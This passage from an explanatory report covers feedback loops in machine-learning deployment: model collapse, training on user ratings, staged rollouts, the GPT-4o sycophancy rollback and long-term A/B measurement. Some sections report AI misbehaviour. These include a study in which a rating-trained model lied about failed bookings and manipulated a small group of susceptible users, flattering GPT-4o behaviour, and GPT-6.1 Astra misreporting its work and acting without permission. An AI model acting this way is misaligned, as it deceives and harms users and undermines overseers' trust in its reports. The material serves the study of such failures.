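Some of the remaining disagreement was about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. One group called this collapse because the model was worse than one trained on real data, while another said it was not, because the error had a limit.

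*Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which a model can stop improving as its training set grows, even when as little as 0.1% of the data is model-made. This is consistent with the finding that error stays bounded when data accumulate, because a model can be worse than it would have been with clean data without getting worse every round. For a release decision, the developer needs to measure both how much worse the model is than one trained on clean data and whether it gets worse with each round.

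Researchers now broadly agree that models collapse when they train only on model-made data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes this collapse as inevitable. They have not settled how much real data is enough to prevent it. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, attribute the inconsistent results of earlier experiments to both the model's architecture and the ratio of real to model-made data. Kazdan and colleagues found that the amount of real data also matters. A little model-made data reduced the error when real data were scarce, but any amount increased it when real data were plentiful.

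Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic decline unlikely under realistic conditions, but expect models to lose some rare material. To see why, suppose each round's model is just a table of word frequencies, and the next round's text is a random sample from it. A word missing from one sample can never return. Under a formula from *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), a word that appeared 20 times in the original text has about a 97% chance of surviving ten rounds, compared with 16% for a word that appeared once.

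A successor model can get worse at rare material with little change in its average error, because rare words contribute little to that average. A developer should therefore test successors separately on rare material, such as minority dialects and obscure facts.

Filtering can help if the filter adds information from outside the training loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* reports that retraining on a model's own output doesn't cause collapse when a human or a better model checks that output. Filtering by the model itself may not prevent collapse, since the model can miss its own mistakes.

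These experiments are much smaller than commercial training, and most of those with language models ran for ten rounds or fewer. It is unclear how the results change with size. Gemma 2 behaved similarly at all three sizes, but *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites several studies in which larger models or datasets made collapse worse. Keeping the earlier data doesn't always stop the decline. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' tests on pictures of faces, error still rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

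### The mixture outside the laboratory

In a rehearsal, the developer chooses the share of model-made text. On the web, nobody knows this share precisely, even for the present.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text written or edited by AI. They used 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that language-model developers often use for training, and corrected for their AI detectors' errors. Among English-only pages, the share was 33%.

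In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported an AI share of only 10% for English pages in July 2026. They used the same archive as Visokay and colleagues and one of the same detectors, so much of the gap probably comes from method. They counted the pages the detector flagged, without correcting for AI text it missed. Visokay and colleagues made that correction and left out pages with little text. A developer rehearsing training on the English web therefore has two recent estimates that differ by a factor of three.

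AI writing is more common on new pages. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it in over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carried a date. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Graphite that attributed about half of new English articles to AI, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. Even if that share stays level, the share of AI text on the whole web can keep rising as new pages are added.

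Extending past trends is risky. According to Visokay and colleagues, the share on the whole web rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. A forecast made in January 2025 by extending the earlier trend would have predicted about 18% for August 2026, which is six points too low.

The share in a training set also depends on which pages the developer selects. It was 29.5% on .com sites, about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, and 11.6% on the few hundred sites most central to the web's link network. A rehearsal should therefore use the developer's own selection rules and a range of mixtures. But a developer can't simply label every page and count. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the collapse experiments offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is safe to train on.

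Much of the AI text on the web also comes from other companies' models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In its theory, a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on another model's output, provided that the other model learns from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models with no stable source to every model that learns from them, directly or through others. Commercial language models learn from large amounts of human text, so few should be this unstable, but a developer can't inspect its rivals' training data to check. A rehearsal with only the developer's own model doesn't test whether collapse could spread to it from other models.

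### When prices follow predictions

In the experiments above, the model generates the new data itself. A model that predicts prices affects its next training set only if people act on its predictions. In *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, Khritankov (2021) simulated this with a service that estimates house prices in Boston.

The service first trains on 30% of the houses in a standard dataset. It then estimates the price of one new house at a time. With probability p, the buyer and seller use the estimate and agree on a price near it. Otherwise, the house sells at its original price in the dataset. When people use the estimate, a smaller value of a second setting, s, keeps the sale price closer to it. Each sale replaces the oldest one in the training data, and the service retrains at regular intervals, for example after every 20 sales.

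As more prices followed the estimates, the model's measured accuracy on held-out sales rose towards a perfect score. It rose because the prices in those sales increasingly reflected the model's own estimates, not because the model had learned more about what houses were worth. A developer watching the score would have seen only improvement.

Accuracy rose faster when more people used the estimates and kept close to them. When people used them less than half the time, accuracy sometimes failed to reach this level and could fall. Khritankov suggests checking for a loop when p is above 0.5 and s is below 1.

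These thresholds are only a rough guide, because they changed with the model. When people used three-quarters of the estimates, a linear model approached perfect accuracy if s was below about 1.25, but a more flexible model based on decision trees did so only if s was below 0.5. The flexible model's accuracy also became erratic, and stopped approaching perfection, when the service retrained after almost every sale. A developer could measure p and s in a small trial, then rerun the simulation with its own model and retraining schedule.

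### Training on simulated approval

A model's outputs can also affect its successor through users' ratings. Even if a developer keeps all model-written text out of the next training set, those ratings can determine which replies training reinforces, as may have happened with GPT-4o.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues rehearsed this loop with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until approval levelled off.

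The experiments covered four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel booking, advice about risky decisions, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the travel setting, for example, the booking software failed in a way the user couldn't see. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, because users tended to give poor ratings when it admitted the error.

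At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour. In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users rate sensibly and only a small share reward encouragement of harmful habits. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent, but the researchers report that the result didn't require this description.

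Such a small group is enough because the model can treat its members differently without losing approval from anyone else. The group's small size also makes the problem hard to find. If the model harms every susceptible user and nobody else, only 2% of conversations are harmful, and a test without such users will show no harm.

Standard tests missed the problem. The researchers ran published benchmarks for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores often barely changed, even when all users had rewarded harmful replies. In the therapy setting, when 2% of users were susceptible, the retrained model scored the same as the original.

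Two common remedies also worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but began talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

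A developer who rehearses training this way should therefore inspect replies to the same kinds of users and requests as in training. In the experiment, language-model judges examining such replies recognized open encouragement of harmful behaviour but often missed subtler manipulation.

The researchers found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but they didn't test real users. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find and exploit a small group with harmful preferences if the ratings include such a group, but not how large that group is among a chatbot's actual users. The conversations had only one or two rounds of replies because training on longer ones was unstable, so the experiment can't show whether a model would learn to build up a user's reliance over weeks.

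Rehearsals can also produce the successive models a developer needs to calculate loop strength. Seasonal changes and product updates cannot distort the comparison between these models, but the estimate is only as realistic as the simulated users' ratings.

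## Releasing to a small share of users first

A staged rollout tests the new version with real users instead of the stand-ins used in simulations and training rehearsals. The developer might release it to 1% of users at first, then to 10%, 50% and 100% if the measurements at each step are acceptable.

### Stages, tests and rollbacks

Each stage usually includes an A/B test. People who still have the old version form the comparison group, so a holiday or a news event affects both groups alike. In small tests of ChatGPT, OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

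A stopping rule specifies in advance which results will halt the rollout, such as a 20% rise in complaints. If the developer checks often, the rule has to require stronger evidence. Testing each day's data separately at the usual 5% significance level gives a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in 14 days, even if the two versions are identical. The rule also covers only what the developer measures.

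In a rollback, the developer returns everyone to the old version, but ratings of the withdrawn version stay in the logs, and a later model can learn from them unless the developer removes them. People may also keep new habits, like the X users who went on following accounts they had found through the ranked feed.

For users in the first stage of a staged rollout, the new version has already been released. In April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a 1% stage would have exposed 5 million people. Developers usually choose these users at random, without asking them, so the group includes some people whom a faulty version could harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. A random 1% of 800 million users would include about 5,600 such people, too few to have much effect on an average over all 8 million.

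OpenAI staged its 2019 release of GPT-2 by model size rather than by share of users. Between February and November, the company published four versions of this language model, each larger than the last, and watched for misuse between releases. Anyone could download each version, so there was no comparison group, and OpenAI couldn't take back the copies.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in an A/B test, but OpenAI withdrew it within days of full release. The company published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then a longer one on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

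OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

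Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. Results from offline evaluations, which use fixed data, also looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

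According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user, and employees opened a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. In both accounts, the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to these concerns.

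The rollout to everyone began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

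### Why the test gave the wrong answer

The A/B test may have measured users' approval accurately, but the new reward had also trained the model to win that approval. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that people approve of 60% of flattering replies and 40% of candid ones. If flattering replies rise from 10% to 14% of the total, overall approval rises from 42% to 42.8%. The test records an improvement, and a version that flattered even more would score higher. A developer can't use such a test to detect a loop that rewards approval, because the loop's harmful effect and the test's measure of success rise together.

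Daily return has a similar weakness. People may come back because the chatbot is useful, or because it praises them.

OpenAI could have found the flattery without a rollout by replaying recorded conversations and grading the model's replies. But the episode provides little evidence of how much more flattering later versions would have become. Ratings from users of earlier models helped produce a more flattering model, which is one pass around the user loop, and neither of OpenAI's accounts describes a second pass.

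The comparison group was also a problem. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those updates included GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. A test against GG could show only how much HH added to the flattery already there. If a developer allows each update to raise flattery by up to 3 percentage points over the previous one, five updates that each add 2 points will all pass, even though the total rise is 10 points. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older version as well would reveal the total rise.

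### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, give testers' judgement more weight, offer an early-testing phase for volunteers, and improve its A/B measures. In its first account, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

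OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model on a fixed set of messages, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Measuring the suspected harm directly is a better use of an A/B test than relying on whether users liked the replies.

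OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, which could bring the old problem back. If the same grader supplies both the reward and the test result, the model may learn kinds of flattery that the grader doesn't detect, and the score will still improve. User feedback also remained part of training, since OpenAI continuously trained GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each message, on signals including users' preferences between responses.

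In October 2025, OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory responses to users in distress by 65 to 80%. The company still faced commercial pressure to raise use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

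When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day. Some users who were attached to it protested, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A developer may find a flattering version much harder to withdraw after months of use than after a weekend.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour. The model sometimes misreported what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company found these faults in internal testing. Neither article connects the decision with the promises of 2025. The cancellation is evidence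 that OpenAI will stop a release over a model's behaviour, but not that its tests would catch a feedback loop, since testers could see these faults before any user had reacted to the model.

### How a small share weakens the loop

Even with a good measure, most of a data loop can go undetected at an early stage, because records from people on the old version dilute the feedback. Viewers whom the model couldn't affect had the same effect in the earlier example.

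Suppose the video service has a loop strength of 0.9, gives the new model to a share p of users and trains it on everyone's records. The effective loop strength is then 0.9p, and the resting value is 10/(1 − 0.9p). The table gives the results, in minutes, once retraining has settled at each stage.

| Share with the new model | Resting prediction | Watch time with the new model | Watch time with the old version |
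|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 19.1 | 10 |
| 10% | 11.0 | 19.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 18.2 | 26.4 | 10 |
| 90% | 52.6 | 57.4 | 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | No users left |

Expanding the release from 1% to 10% of users barely changes the prediction. More than half of the total rise comes in the last step, from 90% to 100%, when the developer has seen four acceptable stages and is least likely to expect trouble. A loop of strength 1.1 grows without limit after full release but settles at every stage below about 91% of users.

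These figures assume that the old version has no effect on watch time, both groups produce equal amounts of data per person, and everyone responds fully before the next retraining. They also assume that the service stays at each stage for many rounds and that the response stays linear up to 100 minutes. If the old version had its own loop of strength 0.5, the resting prediction would start from 20 minutes instead of 10, but it would still reach 100 at full release.

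The developer can calculate the loop strength, b, from the 1% stage. The two groups differ by 9.1 minutes and the prediction is 10.1, so b is 9.1/10.1, or about 0.9. With this value, the formula for full release, a/(1 − b), gives a forecast of 100 minutes. A small error in b would change that forecast greatly, and viewers may respond differently to predictions much higher than any they have seen. But a developer who took the 9-minute difference as the effect of full release would underestimate that effect by a factor of ten.

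### When the two versions learn from each other

In the example, the old version doesn't respond to the new data, but in practice both versions often keep learning from the same pool of records during a test. Each then behaves differently than it would alone. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias, a form of interference that can occur even if people in the two groups never interact. The researchers argue that an A/B test should preserve the feedback between an algorithm and its own users but suppress the feedback between the two algorithms.

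Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias in a test on a large commercial recommender. The test assigned whole countries either to a version that promoted recently published content or to the usual version. Among countries with the usual version, engagement with recent content rose more where people's viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that got the new version. The likely reason is that the shared system learned which new items were appealing from clicks in the countries with the new version, then recommended those items elsewhere. If so, the difference between the groups understated the effect of switching everyone to the new version. The evidence is a correlation across countries, and they acknowledge that it doesn't rigorously establish the cause.

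Sharing data can also make the worse algorithm look better in a comparison. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) works out when this happens, using the example of a platform that recommends cleaning companies and learns only from customers' ratings.

Suppose a good company satisfies 80% of its customers and a bad one satisfies 20%. A "greedy" algorithm tries each company once and then always recommends the one with the higher average rating. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the good company disappoints its first customer while the bad one satisfies its own. The good company's average is then zero and the bad company's can never fall that low, so the algorithm never recommends the good company again. An algorithm that explores, by sometimes recommending the company with the lower average, would collect more ratings for the good company and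 correct the mistake, but it would also send some customers to the worse company.

When an A/B test compares a greedy algorithm with one that explores, and both learn from the same ratings, the greedy algorithm can use the other's exploration to correct its mistakes. It then gets higher ratings than the exploring algorithm because it benefits from the exploration without having to try uncertain recommendations itself. If the platform then gives the greedy algorithm to everyone, exploration stops and the algorithm's mistakes can become permanent.

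Li and colleagues prove that when the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected total loss from poor recommendations grows in proportion to the number of users. In the shared test, that loss stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm's loss keeps growing. The test therefore favors the wrong algorithm, and more data makes that result look more certain. When an algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test usually favors the better one, because the worse algorithm keeps exploring even with access to the other's data. They prove this for two standard families of algorithms.

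A staged rollout can reveal the problem. If the average outcome over all users falls as more users get the apparently better algorithm, that algorithm may have been relying on the other one's exploration. Checking for this takes little extra work because the developer is increasing the share anyway. But the proof shows only that the average outcome gets worse at some point between no users and all of them, so the drop might not appear until the last step. The check also compares different periods, so a seasonal fall in satisfaction could cause a false warning.

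### Keeping the versions apart

The most direct remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data, which also restores the full strength of the feedback loop. In the video example, a model trained only on the records of the 1% who use it would move towards 100 minutes, though slowly.

The drawback is that each model learns from less data. If 1% of users get the new version, it gets one record for every 99 the old version gets, so it may do worse for that reason alone. A developer can make the comparison fairer by choosing a control group of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but both models are then worse than they would be at full scale. Some designs also split the catalogue, so each group sees only its own half of the items. In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, this removed the most bias at the main setting they report, but it can distort the result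 if one algorithm benefits more than the other from a large catalogue.

Clustered assignment puts whole groups of similar users, such as countries, on the same version. Each version then learns about a user mostly from other people on that version, and both models can still train on all the data. But there are far fewer countries than users, so the estimate is less precise, and the versions still influence each other when users in different countries share tastes. In the same simulations, clustering removed the least bias of the three designs, though it didn't add a new bias from smaller datasets or catalogues.

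*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes weighted training, which keeps all the data but counts some records more than others. Suppose half of the users have each version. The new version shows 80% long videos and the old one 40%, so the pooled data contains 60% long videos and matches neither version. A record of a long video has a two-thirds chance of coming from the new version. To train the new model, the developer divides that chance by the new version's share of users, which is one half, and gives the record a weight of 4/3. A record of a short video has a one-quarter chance, so its weight is 1/2. The weighted pool is then 80% long videos (60% × 4/3), as it would be if everyone had the new version. In practice, the developer needs an additional model to estimate these chances.

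Si compared the methods in simulated tests with 1.28 million users each. The two versions differed in how much weight the ranking gave to the chance that a viewer would finish a video. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect on viewing time, in the simulation's units, with the standard deviation over 100 tests in brackets.

| Method | Half of users on the new version | A fifth of users on the new version |
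|---|---|---|
| Shared data | −0.059 (0.009) | −0.056 (0.012) |
| No retraining during the test | −0.047 (0.008) | −0.046 (0.011) |
| Separate data | 0.008 (0.042) | 0.021 (0.052) |
| Weighted training | −0.005 (0.012) | −0.008 (0.014) |

Freezing the models removes the interference, but it also removes the feedback the developer wants to measure, so it helps little. Training the models on separate data gives a nearly correct answer on average, but a single test can be far off, and a company normally runs only one. Weighted training did best in Si's simulation, though Si also designed the method.

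Both remedies also make the usual significance tests unreliable. When Si gave both groups the same version, the tests should have found a difference in viewing time about 5% of the time, but they found one 65% of the time with separate data and 9% with weighted training. For the share of short videos, the figures were 94% and 45%. Weighted training also requires the company to run two copies of its prediction model, which is expensive when the model is large.

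A chatbot developer who trains every few months avoids most of this interference during a short test, because neither version changes. But to measure a complete round of the user loop, the developer would have to train two successors instead of one, each on one group's ratings, and give each to that same group. The developer would roughly double the cost of that part of training and would knowingly give some users a model that may flatter them more.

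## Estimating slow changes in users from short experiments

The A/B tests in a staged rollout usually last days or weeks, but people can take months to adapt to a product. They may learn to ignore parts of it, come to rely on it, or slowly lose interest. These changes are part of the user loop, and a short test records only their beginning.

Much of the evidence on slow adaptation comes from online advertising. Showing an extra ad earns money today but may lead people to ignore ads or leave, so companies have had good reason to pay for long experiments.

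### Giving both groups the same version

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* how Google measures what users of its search engine have learned. Two groups use different versions for about three months. Google then gives both groups the same version, and any remaining difference in behavior must come from what the users learned earlier.

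Suppose a search engine shows one group two ads per page and the other group four. The table gives invented figures for ad clicks per 1,000 searches.

| Period | Two-ad group | Four-ad group |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, different versions | 100 | 160 |
| Week 12, different versions | 100 | 136 |
| Week 13, two ads for everyone | 100 | 85 |

A one-week test would show that four ads bring 60% more clicks. By week 12 the lead has shrunk to 36%, perhaps because people have learned to ignore ads, or because of the season or a change elsewhere in the ad system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to adjust for such changes through modelling. In week 13 both groups see the same kind of page at the same time, so these outside changes don't affect the comparison, and the remaining gap of 15% is due to learned behaviour.

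The drawback is that the result is available only after the treatment has ended. To follow the learning as it happens, Google runs a second experiment in which a new random sample of users gets the four-ad version each day, for that day only. Both groups see the same version on any given day, but only the long-term group has had weeks to get used to it. If the daily samples click 160 times in week 6 and the long-term group clicks 144 times, the long-term group has learned to click 10% less.

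In ten tests of different ad loads and ranking methods, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, so the final level can be extrapolated from a shorter experiment. In the example, people click 10% less after six weeks and 15% less after twelve, so the second six weeks added half as much as the first. If each later six-week period adds half as much as the one before, the total drop approaches 20%. The four-ad page would then settle at 128 clicks, a lead of 28% instead of 60%.

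*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more willing to click on ads after seeing or clicking relevant ads that led to good pages, and less willing after poor ones. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The paper describes the effect on the business as positive but gives no figures.

The method can miss learning that people can't show on the old version. For example, someone who has learned to use a new button can't use it after the button is removed. The daily comparison avoids this problem because both groups have the new version. Because advertisers and website owners deal with both groups of users, neither comparison measures how they respond.

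### Estimating learning from an ordinary A/B test

Google's design requires extra groups and planning. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose a simpler estimate that Microsoft can calculate from a normal A/B test. It is the change in the treatment group since the first period, minus the change in the control group:

learned effect = (Tₜ − T₁) − (Cₜ − C₁)

Here T and C are the two groups' averages, and the subscripts give the period. In the example above, the estimate for week 12 is (136 − 160) − (100 − 100) = −24 clicks.

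This difference-in-differences estimate assumes that the gap between the groups would have stayed constant if nobody had learned anything. Suppose instead that people click on all ads 10% less often after Christmas. The four-ad group falls from 160 clicks to 144 and the two-ad group from 100 to 90, so the formula gives −6 even though neither group has learned anything. Sadeghi and colleagues consider large errors of this kind rare and suggest running the test for longer or repeating it at another time of year.

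Their method needs only two groups, so each is larger and the estimate is more precise. In a simulated 14-day test, its estimate of the learned effect had a standard error of 0.049, compared with 0.105 for a version of Google's design that needed many groups.

A case from Sadeghi and colleagues shows why the direction of a trend matters. On the MSN homepage, Microsoft replaced a button for Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app, and clicks on the button rose by 28%. The increase shrank quickly from day to day. Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people clicked because they expected Outlook.com, and stopped once they learned that the button had changed. If Microsoft had looked only at the average, it would have mistaken this confusion for success. It ended the test early to avoid annoying users.

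### Predicting the long term from short-term measures

Another approach uses a surrogate, a short-term measure that stands in for the long-term outcome. A developer might use past records to learn how activity in the first two weeks predicts activity six months later, then apply that relationship to a new test. A surrogate index combines several short-term measures into one prediction.

A surrogate works only if the change affects the long-term outcome entirely through the measures the developer recorded. The long-term effect is s × r + u, where s is the effect of the change on the short-term measure, r is the effect of that measure on the outcome, and u is the effect of the change through all other paths. An estimate based on the surrogate includes only s × r and omits u.

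Suppose each extra day of chatbot use in the first fortnight raises the chance that a person is still a user after six months by 4 percentage points. A new version adds half a day, so the surrogate, early use, predicts a gain of 2 points. But the new version also invents more facts, which users discover only later, and this lowers the chance by 5 points without affecting use in the first fortnight. The true effect is a loss of 3 points. Testing the new version on more people for a fortnight would make the estimate of the 2-point gain more precise but wouldn't reveal the 5-point loss.

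The value of r can also be wrong. People with a lot of free time use a product more both this month and next year, so early use can seem to cause later use in past records when free time causes both.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested the approach at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. They used the first 14 days of data from 1,098 test versions of personalization algorithms to predict each version's 63-day results. They report that the predicted and actual results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

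That figure is less impressive than it looks, because most changes had no significant effect. Always answering "no effect" would have matched the 63-day result about 79% of the time. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. The surrogate found no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases and the full test in 79%, so they must have disagreed in at least 7.5% of cases.

The results for launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that the surrogate would have launched, 79% were significant improvements after 63 days and none were significantly harmful. The surrogate would have launched 65% of all the changes that were significant improvements. Zhang and colleagues argue that Netflix could make up for the missed improvements by running about 53% more tests, which is feasible if each takes two weeks instead of two months.

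This argument suits a company looking for many small gains. A developer worried about a feedback loop wants to avoid missing one serious harm, and extra tests of other changes don't help with that. The outcome in the Netflix tests was also an average over all 63 days, so it included the 14 days used for the prediction, which were 22% of the period.

### When the change stays in place

Standard surrogate methods were designed for treatments that end, such as a job training course, but a released model continues to affect people every day. In *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore predict one week at a time. They use the experiment to learn how each group's behaviour in one week depends on its behaviour in earlier weeks, then use each predicted week to help predict the next.

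Suppose the new version adds 1 search per person in the first week, and the effect in each later week is 1 plus half of the previous week's effect. The effects are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. An analyst who stopped after two weeks and assumed that the effect would stay the same would forecast a long-run effect of 1.5 instead of 2.

This method requires that earlier exposure affects later behaviour only through the recorded measures. It also requires the relationship between one week and the next to stay the same after the experiment ends. Analysts can partly test the second assumption by comparing weeks within the experiment, but they can't test the first directly.

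Huang and colleagues tried the method on two experiments with the search function in WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. The first lasted seven weeks and involved 1.3 million people, half of whom saw shortcuts to their recently used mini-programs (small apps inside WeChat). Using only data from the first two weeks, the method predicted an effect of 1.347 in week 7, in the study's units. The actual effect was 1.278.

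The second experiment followed 3.6 million people for 20 weeks and added trending topics to the search box. The effect showed no clear decline for seven weeks, then fell steadily after the eighth, and WeChat didn't launch the feature. A test of one or two months would have missed most of this decline. Using data from the first eight to ten weeks, the method predicted the downward trend.

Across both experiments, the method's average bias was 59.8% lower than that of the simpler forecasts. But in the 20-week experiment, its mean squared error, which also counts random scatter, was 1.3 to 2.2 times that of assuming a constant effect. This was because errors in early predictions carried over into later ones. The method is therefore better for predicting the direction of an effect's trend than its exact size.

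### Where short and long tests disagreed

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on industry experience collected at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The table gives four of the published cases it cites.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher than in the control group after a year |
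| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking | Activity was higher after a month, with about 0.4% more impressions | Activity was lower after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks | Watch time was higher than in the holdout group after three months |
| Pinterest added badges to draw attention to new content | Daily users rose by 7% | The gain shrank to 2.5% |

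In the first three cases, a developer who relied on the early result would have been wrong about the direction of the effect. The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, but overrepresented in published accounts because surprising results are more interesting. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

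Participants said, however, that reversals are more common when a company changes how it weighs the quality or relevance of content, charges game players more aggressively, or experiments with prices. An update that makes a chatbot more flattering or less truthful changes content quality, so chatbot developers have less reason than most to trust the early direction of an effect.

More often, a short experiment gets the direction of an effect right but its size wrong. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners to the music service Pandora. From June 2014 to April 2016, nine groups heard different numbers of ads, and the highest group heard 84% more ads per hour than the lowest. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end. The effect took 12 to 15 months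 to level off.

About 40% of the final loss came from people who stopped listening entirely, and another 42% from people who listened on fewer days. The remaining 18% came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service. Losing those who stopped listening entirely is an example of the sampling loop described at the start. If Pandora had measured only daily listening time among active listeners, it would have missed most of the loss.

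The time needed also depends on the outcome measured. In a second Pandora experiment, which followed more than seven million users over 18 months, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found that listening took more than a year to stabilize, while paid subscriptions took less than six months.

### Holdout groups

A company with a holdout group can observe the long-term effect instead of predicting it. Since 2013 Facebook has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, who see almost no ads. It assigns people to this group when they open an account, so they have no earlier habits to unlearn.

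Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, compared this group with ordinary users in 13 countries. The ordinary users, who saw ads, spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. The researchers also offered 53,166 people money to give up Facebook for a month, with a small chance that the offer would be carried out. The median amount people wanted was $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

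The study has no short test for comparison, but it shows that two long-term measures can lead to different conclusions. Time spent suggests that ads make Facebook noticeably worse for users, while the payments suggest that any harm is small. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta, think ads may lead people away from Facebook and that time spent is a poor guide to how much people value Facebook.

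The survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the previous month. If ads had made some users quit, their low valuations would be missing from the group with ads, and the comparison would understate the harm.

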